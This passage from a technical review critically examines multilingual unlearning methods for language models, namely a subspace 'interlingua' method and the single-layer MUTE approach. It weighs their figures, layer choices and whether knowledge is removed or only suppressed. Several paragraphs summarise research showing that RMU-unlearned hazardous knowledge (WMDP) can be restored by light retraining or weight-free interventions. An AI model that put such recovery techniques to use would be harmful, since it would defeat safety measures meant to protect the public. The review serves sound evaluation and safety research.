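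The strongest competing method was FLAT, which trains the model further with a modified loss on the forget set. In English, FLAT came fairly close to the subspace method. Its forget quality of 0.0841 misses the 0.1 threshold but would pass TOFU's own, and its utility was slightly higher. In Spanish, it fell far short at any threshold, with a forget quality of only about 10⁻¹². This corresponds to a D of 26 points, compared with 27 before unlearning, so FLAT left the Spanish truth ratios almost unchanged.

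The subspace method transferred less well in the other direction. After unlearning in Hindi, Llama 3 scored 0.00165 in English and about 4 × 10⁻⁵ in Spanish. Lizzo and Heck attribute such asymmetries to the larger amount of English in the training data, an explanation that would fit the adjusted linear model.

### Changing only the script

Hindi passed in romanised text but failed in Devanagari. Aya 23 followed the same pattern. After unlearning in English, it scored 0.149 in romanised Hindi but 0.040 in Devanagari, and 0.153 in romanised Chinese but 0.046 in Chinese characters. Unlearning also worked better when it was done in romanised text. After unlearning in romanised Hindi, Llama 3 passed in English with 0.112.

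Poor translation into Devanagari is unlikely to be the cause. Lizzo and Heck report that bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each script and approved 96.5% of the Devanagari ones and 94.25% of the romanised ones. A better explanation is that names and book titles look more alike, and split into more similar tokens, when both texts use Latin letters.

The pass and fail marks make the effect look larger than it is. After English unlearning in Llama 3, D differs by only 2 points (8 versus 10). In Llama 4, Hindi narrowly failed in both scripts, with 0.085 in Devanagari and 0.095 in Latin letters.

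It is less clear whether unlearning carries over between the two scripts. In Llama 3, unlearning in romanised Hindi worked as well for Devanagari (0.153) as unlearning in Devanagari (0.154). But Skow and colleagues, using other unlearning methods, found that forgetting hardly carried over in either direction. They infer that these methods suppress particular ways of asking rather than the underlying meaning.

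The subspace method may reach more of what the scripts share, but the two groups also measured forgetting differently. Testing both kinds of method with both measures would help show whether the difference in method or in measurement matters.

### Unlearning in several languages together

Lizzo and Heck also ran the unlearning on all but one of the language versions and tested the model on the one they had left out. They did this with Llama 4, Magistral and Aya 23, but not with Llama 3. The table gives forget quality for Llama 4.

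| Version left out | Best result from one other version | All other versions together | Unlearning in the tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.369 |
| Spanish | 0.218 | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| Italian | 0.293 | 0.350 | 0.460 |
| Hindi | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.267 |

Joint unlearning did better in every row, as the linear model predicts when the shared parts of several updates add up. However, the gains are hard to interpret. If two models matched perfectly on the truth ratio, p-values from repeated tests would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.423 is not clearly better than 0.218. The Hindi gain moves the model past the threshold, but D changes by only about half a percentage point. Hindi was also not fully held out, because the joint unlearning included Hindi written in Latin letters.

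The researchers say that joint unlearning helped for every version left out, but their tables contain at least one clear exception. In Aya 23, joint unlearning gave 0.165 in Spanish, while English alone gave 0.248. For Italian in Magistral, the two were practically equal. The Hindi row above is also uncertain, because two tables give 0.085 for Llama 4 in Devanagari after unlearning in romanised Hindi, but another gives 0.285, which would be much better than the joint result.

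### Removing the common part and the remainder

In the central experiment, Lizzo and Heck treated the forget set in each language as a separate task, extracted the task directions for each language, and compared them. In a two-dimensional plot for Aya 23, the directions from different languages were close together. Such plots distort distances, so the more important evidence comes from removing directions.

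They first projected the directions shared by all the languages, which they call an interlingua, out of the weights. Every language then passed the forget-quality test, and utility stayed high. In a separate experiment, they removed only the directions for one language that were orthogonal to the shared ones. That language passed the test with a modest loss of utility, while the others showed little or no forgetting. They report both results in a chart and don't give exact values in the text.

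The abstract, however, says that removing the shared part "harms all languages". The two accounts agree if "harms" means that the model forgets the target facts, but contradict each other if it means that the model loses general ability. Removing a space that carried all meaning between languages would be very unlikely to leave general ability intact. If general ability did stay high, the method removed only the small part of the shared directions that these facts depend on, and "interlingua" is too broad a name for that part.

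Finding the overlap also required forget examples in every language. No language was held out, so the experiment does not show that a developer with only English examples could find the same directions.

### One copy or several

The linear model gives the same results when each language has its own copy of each fact. The results therefore don't establish the obvious reading, that the model stores each fact mainly once, in a form that all languages use, with small additions for each language.

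There, an English question enters as e_en = s + a_en and a Korean one as e_ko = s + a_ko. The simplest estimate of the common direction is their sum:

u = e_en + e_ko = 2s + a_en + a_ko

Subtracting the overlap with Korean from the English vector, as in the protective step, leaves

r = e_en − ½ e_ko = ½ s + a_en − ½ a_ko

The table compares a single shared entry, v sᵀ, with separate copies, v a_enᵀ + v a_koᵀ. It gives the scores after projecting one direction out of each matrix. These scores are the same for any answer language.

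| Direction removed | Shared entry, English question | Shared entry, Korean question | Separate copies, English question | Separate copies, Korean question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common direction u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English remainder r | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Meaning alone, s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing u erases the fact in both languages, even when each has its own copy, because u contains both language markers. Adding more languages to the sum does not change this. Removing r leaves the response to a Korean question unchanged in either case, because the experimenter constructed r to be at right angles to e_ko.

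As before, only removing s by itself distinguishes the two arrangements. Lizzo and Heck's method uses many directions in each layer and compares them with unrelated control tasks, so it may isolate meaning better than a simple sum. Lizzo and Heck would have to show this separately, for example by checking that the common directions no longer identify the language of a question. Without such a check, their experiment shows that some set of directions affects all languages together, but not how many copies of a fact the model stores.

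The experiment also does not show whether the facts were erased. The 2024 version of the method changed only the attention matrices. If the multilingual version does the same, and if feed-forward networks store most facts, the subtraction may only prevent the model from retrieving them.

The interpretation also depends on which languages the models first learned the facts in. The models showed knowledge of the authors in every language tested, but the setup description does not specify whether they learned from one translation or all.

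### How reliable the figures are

Lizzo and Heck invented the method that performs best in their comparison. This is common in the field, but it makes their treatment of the rival methods important, and their tables contain several oddities.

After unlearning in English with any of three rival methods, Llama 3 and Llama 2 have almost the same Spanish utility. For example, training on "I don't know" answers leaves them at 0.0506 and 0.0507, although Llama 3 started at 0.59 and Llama 2, which was weak in Spanish, started at 0.05. With gradient difference, the utility scores of Mixtral and Aya 23, two unrelated models, agree to within 0.0002 in all three combinations of English and Spanish that include Spanish. Their forget qualities are also nearly identical, at around 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻²², even though tiny differences between models should change values this small a great deal.

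The researchers compare Mixtral with its successor Magistral to argue that newer models unlearn better across languages. The figures show another regularity, with Magistral's forget quality exactly 0.010 higher in all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Italian. Separate experiments would hardly produce this pattern, so errors in compiling the tables seem likely. Until the researchers explain these figures or another group repeats the work, the claims about rival methods and newer models deserve little weight.

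Another result also casts doubt on the size of the advantage over other methods. Skow and colleagues taught facts in one language and then used gradient difference to unlearn them in the same language. Access to the facts through other languages fell below the level of a model that had never learned them, so the unlearning did transfer, but it suppressed too much. Their setting and measure differ, but ordinary training methods evidently can have large effects across languages.

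Lizzo and Heck returned to the experiments in October 2026. Their later paper repeats the earlier figures for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, so it is not independent confirmation. It does resolve one inconsistency by consistently giving 0.215 for Mixtral in English, where the earlier tables have both 0.215 and 0.334. It also adds the translation checks and a setting, α, that controls how much of the overlap with related tasks the method removes:

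W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

The method subtracts only what is unique to the unwanted task when α is 1, but everything the task uses, including what it shares, when α is 0. How much forgetting transfers to another language could therefore depend on α as well as on how the model stores the facts.

The later paper also draws a more cautious conclusion from the same numbers. In January, the researchers emphasised that their method carried forgetting into other languages, but in October they focused on Llama 3 passing in English and failing in Devanagari, so a test in one language can't show that private information is inaccessible. They call each way of reaching the information an access path and recommend testing paraphrases, translations and other scripts, then deliberately trying to recover the information. They accept that even these tests could not certify deletion.

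## The same update at shallow, middle and deep layers

Lizzo and Heck subtracted directions throughout the model, so their experiments don't show how much depth matters. Li and colleagues tested this by applying the same update to one layer at a time. Their method, MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure), measures how similarly each layer represents different languages, then updates a single layer in the middle of the model. They conclude that updating that layer removes the targeted knowledge in every language and leaves other knowledge intact. Their tables only partly support this. Updates close to the output did little in every experiment, but some of the best results came from layers that MUTE would not have chosen.

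### How MUTE chooses a layer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how a layer arranges the same set of questions in two languages. Take the hidden states of N questions in language A and compute the dot product of every pair. This gives an N × N table, K_A, and the same questions in language B give K_B. Then

CKA(A, B) = HSIC(K_A, K_B) / √[HSIC(K_A, K_A) · HSIC(K_B, K_B)]

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA is 1 if the questions have the same pattern of similarities in both languages, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. MUTE averages CKA over all pairs of languages.

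The Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS) measures how far hidden states cluster by language. It is a difference between two average cosine similarities:

LRDS = mean cos(different questions, same language) − mean cos(different questions, different languages)

The score is positive if a Spanish question about acids looks more like a Spanish question about gases than like a German one about gases. It is near zero if the language makes no difference.

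A layer qualifies if its CKA is at least the mean over all layers and its LRDS is at most α times the lowest LRDS in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean CKA is 0.647, and with α set to 2.5, the LRDS limit is 0.0096. Layers 8 to 23, half of the model's 32, meet both conditions.

Li and colleagues chose α for each model by inspecting the curves and picking a value that captures the flat stretch where LRDS is low. They used 2.5 for Llama, 4.4 for BLOOM 7B and 1.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's lowest LRDS is 0.0287, three times Llama's limit, so a layer can count as language-agnostic in Qwen with a score that would be too high in Llama.

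They also raised and lowered α by 0.5. This moved the upper edge of the region but never the lower edge. In Llama, the upper edge dropped from layer 23 to layer 17 at the lower value. The Qwen result for α = 1.0 looks wrong. The limit there equals the lowest LRDS, so only one layer should qualify unless several tie exactly, yet the reported region covers layers 19 to 21.

The lower edge matters more for RMU and SimNPO, two of the three unlearning methods Li and colleagues adapted. For these, MUTE uses the earliest layer in the region where CKA is close to its peak, layer 9 in Llama, 5 in BLOOM and 19 in Qwen. For SLUG (Single Layer Unlearning Gradient), which makes its whole change in one step, the rule is to use the deepest layer in the region. That would be layer 23 in Llama, but Li and colleagues use layer 20.

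A perfect score on both measures does not establish that two languages share a representation. Suppose a layer represents each of three questions with one direction in English and another in Korean, and all six directions are at right angles to each other. The questions are equally distinct in both languages, so CKA is 1. Every cosine in the LRDS formula is 0, so LRDS is 0. Both scores are perfect, but no English vector has anything in common with its Korean counterpart. In the linear model with several questions, the languages share the meaning s and CKA is also 1, but LRDS is 0.5 because the language markers make the vectors for questions in the same language similar. The model that shares meaning would therefore score as more language-specific on LRDS.

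The patching experiments are better evidence that real middle layers share meaning across languages. MUTE's region may well overlap with those layers, but the two measures alone would not show that it does.

### Unlearning chemistry at four depths

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and its professional translations, in every language they planned to test. The forget set was 203 high-school chemistry questions per language, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The retain set was about 2,000 history and law questions per language. For Llama, they applied unlearning in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and held out German, French, Hindi and Italian.

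Their main experiment used RMU, which minimises

mean ‖h − c·u‖² over forget tokens + w · mean ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, u a fixed random direction, c the length of the target vector, h₀ the original model's hidden state and w a weight. RMU normally updates three consecutive layers, but Li and colleagues updated only the chosen one. The table gives Llama's accuracy in one unlearning language and two held-out languages.

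| Language and set | Before fine-tuning | Before unlearning | Layer 2 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, forget | 12% | 86% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| German, forget | 5% | 68% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 69% |
| Hindi, forget | 6% | 64% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| English, retain | 5% | 84% | 63% | 77% | 79% | 84% |
| German, retain | 2% | 58% | 1% | 49% | 56% | 58% |
| Hindi, retain | 0% | 23% | 0% | 20% | 24% | 23% |

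At layer 2, RMU erased chemistry but also nearly everything the model could answer about history and law in German. English lost much less, probably because the retain term protected it directly. At layer 9, chemistry accuracy was at most 2% in all seven languages, and German kept 49% on the retain set. At layer 30, almost nothing changed.

The result at layer 9 did not depend on which languages were used for unlearning. Average accuracy after unlearning in German, French and Italian was still about 1% on the forget set. On the retain set it was 54%, compared with 55% after unlearning in the original languages.

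Li and colleagues explain the three outcomes by the roles usually attributed to layers at different depths. Early layers do basic processing that every language needs, so disturbing them ruins the model. Middle layers hold the meaning that languages share. By layer 30, the model has already retrieved the knowledge, and its representations have separated by language.

They also compared MUTE with gradient ascent on all layers. At a high learning rate, gradient ascent reduced average accuracy to 1% on chemistry, but also to 20% on the retain set. At a lower rate, accuracy was 62% on the retain set but still 56% on chemistry. They report no results for rates in between. The two methods also differ in their objective as well as in the layers they update. Running RMU or SimNPO on every layer would have isolated the effect of restricting the update to one layer.

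Gradient ascent in Hindi, another of these baselines, cut Hindi chemistry accuracy from 64% to 2% and Hindi retain accuracy from 23% to 11%. Chemistry and retain accuracy in the other six languages stayed exactly the same, which would be surprising for an update to every layer. *Multilingual Amnesia*, by contrast, found at least some transfer from Hindi.

### Good results outside the selected region

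If unlearning works across languages because of the shared middle layers, updating layers inside the selected region should work better than updating layers outside it. The other experiments often contradict this. The averages below come from the published figures for each language.

| Model and method | Layer | Inside the region? | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 2 | No | 1.0% | 21.9% |
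| Llama, RMU | 9 | Yes | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 2 | No | 0.7% | 55.3% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 3 | No | 0.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 9 | Yes | 0.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama, SLUG | 9 | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, SLUG | 20 | Yes | 35.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen, RMU | 12 | No | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, RMU | 19 | Yes | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, RMU | 23 | Yes | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| BLOOM, RMU | 2 | No | 0.4% | 6.0% |
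| BLOOM, RMU | 5 | Yes | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| BLOOM, RMU | 15 | Yes | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Before unlearning, the averages on the forget and retain sets were 74.9% and 59.1% in Llama, 42.6% and 14.8% in Qwen, and 14.3% and 7.8% in BLOOM.

The SimNPO rows are the strongest evidence against the explanation. At layer 2, German chemistry accuracy fell from 68% to 0%, but German retain accuracy fell only from 58% to 51%, about the same as at layer 9. Disturbing an early layer therefore doesn't necessarily ruin held-out languages, and the collapse under RMU must depend partly on RMU itself. One possible reason is that a hidden state at layer 2 still mostly reflects which word it belongs to. Many words in chemistry questions also appear in history questions, and RMU pushes the hidden states of all of them towards the random vector. The retain term would counteract this only in the three unlearning languages.

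SimNPO at layer 2 also caused forgetting in every held-out language, including Hindi, where chemistry accuracy dropped from 64% to 0%. Under the three-stage picture, training on English, Spanish and Portuguese at a layer that still handles each language separately should not have affected Hindi so selectively. But SimNPO computes its loss at the output, so training can change layer 2 in any way that makes the later, shared layers fail on chemistry. The forgetting can therefore take effect in later layers than the one that was updated.

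The choice of chemistry may also have helped the update transfer, because formulas, numbers and units look much the same in every language and are rare in history and law questions. An update could identify chemistry by these surface features and transfer well without changing any representation of meaning that the languages share. An experiment on invented people would be a harder test, because the questions all look alike.

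In Qwen, the "deep" layer where unlearning mostly failed is layer 23, which is inside the selected region of 19 to 24. Layer 12, which is outside that region, gave far more forgetting than the recommended layer 19, with a loss of 1.6 points of retain accuracy. In BLOOM, layer 2 was about as good as layer 5 and better than layer 15, but BLOOM had learned so little before unlearning that we can't conclude much from its figures.

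Choosing a layer inside the region doesn't guarantee a good result either. Applying SLUG at layer 9 in Llama left the model unable to answer anything. RMU did slightly better at layer 16 than at layer 9, the layer that MUTE's rule selects, but the gap is small enough to be noise. All the accuracies in the per-language tables are whole percentages, which suggests either rounding or a test on only 100 questions.

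### Why the late updates did so little

The failure near the output is the most consistent result, appearing in all three models and, in Llama, with all three algorithms. The proposed explanation doesn't fit it well. Earlier layers have already retrieved the fact, which explains why a late update cannot delete it, but a late update could still stop the model from stating it. And if layer 30 is specific to each language, an update computed partly from English text should at least suppress English answers, but English accuracy stayed at 86%. In the linear model, removing v from the English readout did suppress English answers.

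Changes to later layers can hide facts stored in earlier ones. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) taught a model invented birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by updating only the second. Accuracy on these fell from 98% to 35%, but stayed at 82% on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

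However, Deeb and Roger changed half of the layers, while Li and colleagues changed one, with only a layer or two left after it. A single late layer may have too little influence on the answer, or the update may have been too weak. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that RMU becomes less effective in middle and later layers, and that an adaptive version works in most of them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the adaptive version as setting c, the length of the random target, according to the size of the model's hidden states on the forget set. On this account, standard RMU fails late in the network because its target is the wrong size there, not because of the languages.

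Li and colleagues scaled their target to the typical size of hidden states, but don't say whether they did this separately for each layer. They used the same learning rate and number of steps at every depth (500 steps for RMU), but chose these settings for their performance at the target layer, so the comparison may not be fair. A setting that suits layer 9 may be too strong at layer 2, where 30 later layers can amplify the disturbance, and too weak at layer 30.

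They report that the failure at the late layer persisted when they varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the strength of regularisation, though they give no figures. The SimNPO result supports this to some extent, since SimNPO has no random target to scale and still lowered English chemistry accuracy at layer 30 only from 86% to 81%. Updating a single late layer therefore probably has a real disadvantage. They mention no similar check for the shallow layers, where a gentler RMU update might have spared German.

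### What a score of zero measures

In English, Llama answered 12% of the chemistry questions correctly before it was fine-tuned on them, and 0% to 2% after unlearning at layers 9 and 16. Unlearning therefore left it less accurate than a model that had never been trained on the questions, which does not meet Yoon and colleagues' strict definition.

Even 12% is suspiciously low, since MMLU questions have four options and guessing should give about 25%. Zephyr 7B, an older model of similar size, scored 58% on MMLU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Llama scored only 5% on history and law in English before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say they followed the standard protocol, but choosing the most probable of the four options would hardly give scores this low. Their scoring probably also counted answers in the wrong format as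 errors.

Fine-tuning would then have taught the model the form of the answers as well as their content. The proper reference is a model fine-tuned only on history and law, which would have learned the form of the answers but not the chemistry. It would probably score well above 12% on the forget set, so a score of zero is even further from the target than it looks. Li and colleagues did not train such a model.

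RMU is likely to produce scores this low because its objective rewards making the model's processing of the forget set uniform. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the forget loss into two parts:

‖z̄ − c·u‖² + mean ‖z − z̄‖²

Both are divided by the number of dimensions. Here z is the hidden state of a forget token and z̄ is the average of these states. The loss reaches zero only if every state equals c·u, which means the model represents all chemistry questions by the same point. Later layers then can't distinguish one question from another, or perhaps even detect that the prompt asks for a choice between options. Dang and colleagues show theoretically that steering hidden states this way lowers the model's confidence in its tokens and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. In practice, Łucki and colleagues found that RMU models produced gibberish on the topics they were supposed to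 forget.

A developer who only wants to block dangerous chemistry may not mind gibberish. But gibberish makes the forgetting harder to interpret, because a model that can't process chemistry questions fails on them whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights. The retain set wouldn't reveal this either, since history and law have little in common with chemistry. Questions on physics or biology would show whether the update removed only chemistry or made the model fail on anything that looks like science.

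### The claim that MUTE removes knowledge

Li and colleagues claim that MUTE removes the knowledge instead of suppressing it. As evidence, they used the logit lens to measure the probability of the correct answer inside the model. In English, this probability was 23.0% before fine-tuning and 29.4% after it. It fell to 1.5% after RMU at layer 9 but stayed at 29.4% after RMU at layer 30.

These figures seem to be a poor measure of knowledge. Fine-tuning raised English chemistry accuracy by 74 percentage points but the internal probability by only 6, and unlearning then lowered that probability by 28. If the answer is one of four letters, a model that knows no chemistry should give the right letter a probability of about 25%, close to Llama's starting value. A probability of 1.5% suggests that the model no longer predicts a letter at all.

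RMU would also lower the logit-lens probability even if it removed no knowledge. It trains the hidden states at layer 9 to match a random vector, and the logit lens reads hidden states rather than weights. A low probability from layer 9 onwards is therefore mainly evidence that the training met its objective.

The design of the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the updates removed the knowledge. An update at layer 9 leaves the weights of the other 31 layers unchanged. Fine-tuning could adjust every layer, so some of what the model learned was probably in those 31. Separate updates at layers 2, 4, 9 and 16 also each reduced chemistry accuracy to 2% or less. If a fact were stored in only one of these layers, at most one of the updates could have removed it, and if it were spread across several, each update would have left part of it in place.

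Li and colleagues cite Łucki and colleagues for the logit-lens test, but that paper's results are a reason not to treat the test as proof. Łucki and colleagues examined a version of Zephyr 7B in which RMU had been used to unlearn hazardous biology in English. The model's accuracy on questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, had fallen from 64% to 30%. Reading answers from the model's layers with the logit lens gave at most 32% accuracy at any layer, not far above chance.

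Yet the knowledge was still in the weights. A little further training, even on unrelated material, restored most of the lost accuracy. So did interventions that left the weights unchanged and so could only draw on what they already contained. One of these brought accuracy back to 65%. NPO was somewhat harder to undo than RMU. A little training on unrelated material raised accuracy to 53% after NPO, compared with 62% after RMU, but more such training undid both, and NPO had also damaged the model's general ability more. NPO's greater resistance may be a reason to prefer SimNPO to RMU within MUTE, but nobody has tested how hard a single-layer SimNPO update is to undo.

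Deeb and Roger make the idea of removal precise. Take a question with two possible answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the other answer been true. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning process and I the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

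They cannot compute this for a real model, so they tested whether further training on some of the unlearned facts would bring back other, independent ones. It did, and for facts from pretraining, models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same further training. This held for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

By contrast, when facts had been taught by fine-tuning, models recovered less than 35% of their accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but still recovered much of it after RMU. This case is closer to MUTE, where fine-tuning had taught or reinforced the answers, which suggests that RMU's forgetting would be fragile there too. Deeb and Roger used only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and failing to recover a fact would not prove that it had been removed. In their experiment with facts confined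 to the first half of the layers, accuracy rose back from 35% to 83%.

Newer work is consistent with this. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) measured how easily a model could complete forgotten answers from a short opening as training continued. It found a sharp rebound after RMU with ordinary updates, and a smaller one when the updates were computed differently. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to how RMU changes the hidden states. Much of the change is along the directions in which those states already vary most, and such changes are easy to reverse.

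*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tried to make RMU more durable with a specialized training technique, but this changed the results by only about one percentage point. The paper attributes this to how few layers RMU changes, because the technique helps more when unlearning can adjust more of the weights. If that is right, MUTE may have made the problem worse by cutting the update from three layers to one. The same paper proposes erasing knowledge in the input embeddings, the table where the model looks up each token's vector, which is about as far as possible from a shared middle layer.

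None of these tests used MUTE, and Li and colleagues report no attempt to recover the chemistry knowledge. On present evidence, a single-layer RMU update is much more likely to suppress knowledge in every language than to remove it.

### Whether storage tells developers where to intervene

MUTE is based on the idea that the best place to edit a model is where the relevant representation is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions the usual support for this idea, which comes from finding a promising layer, editing it and checking that the model's behaviour changes. A successful edit doesn't show that a stronger localisation signal leads to better edits, that the layer is necessary, or that it is the best choice. For MUTE, SimNPO's success at layer 3 shows that the selected region was not necessary, and the result at Qwen's layer 12 raises doubts that it was the best choice.

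*LACUNA* (2026) summarises the research on this question, citing Hase et al. (2023) and Lee et al. (2025), as showing that when unlearning and editing succeed, it is not because they target the parameters that localisation methods identify. It also points out that many evaluations are circular. Researchers seldom know where a model stores a fact, so they use one localisation method to define the right answer and then score other methods against it. *LACUNA* avoids this by choosing which parameters will hold the knowledge before the model is trained on it.

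Other results favour localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the feed-forward layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the requested attribute. It hypothesises that changing the lookup is more robust than changing the extraction, because someone could find another way to extract a fact that still passes through the network.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) tested localisation on a model that handles images as well as text. Restricting NPO to the feed-forward layers that ranked highest in causal tests gave substantial forgetting with little other damage. Updating middle-ranked layers gave too little forgetting, and updating low-ranked or random layers gave forgetting only by ruining the model. Attention also had a strong peak in the causal tests, but changing it hardly affected performance on the forget set, so a causal signal was not enough by itself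 to identify where to apply the update.

The methods may disagree partly because CKA and LRDS identify layers where languages resemble one another, without testing for chemistry knowledge. Such a layer need not store the facts or separate chemistry cleanly from history. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) suggests that this separation matters. With the data and algorithms held constant, models that kept the forget and retain knowledge more distinct gave better results under all three unlearning algorithms tested. If topics become easier to tell apart at deeper layers, that could also explain RMU's gradual improvement with depth in Llama, where German retain accuracy rose from 1% at layer 2 to 35% at layer 4, 49% at layer 9 and 56% at layer 16. Measuring how distinct the topics are at each layer, alongside CKA and LRDS, would help to distinguish this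 explanation from one based on language similarity.

Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plan to change only the layers that hold the knowledge to be removed, and mention MUTE as a similar approach. They want to find these layers with causal tests like those of Meng and colleagues, then combine editing with unlearning. An editing method normally looks for the hidden state that makes the model give a chosen new answer. Bronec and Helcl would instead minimise the NPO loss to find the state that best suppresses the old answer, then adjust the weights to produce that state, so they would not need to invent a replacement for each fact.

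They expect this to preserve more of the model's other abilities and make forgetting more robust to paraphrase and translation. The proposal has no results yet, and it assumes the link between storage and intervention that *LACUNA* disputes. The planned dataset could still help test that link. It will combine real facts with invented personal data, initially in languages that include Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, while Greek has its own script, so the researchers could compare transfer between very close and more distant languages. They could also use the real facts to test knowledge from pretraining, without first teaching the model the answers in every language.
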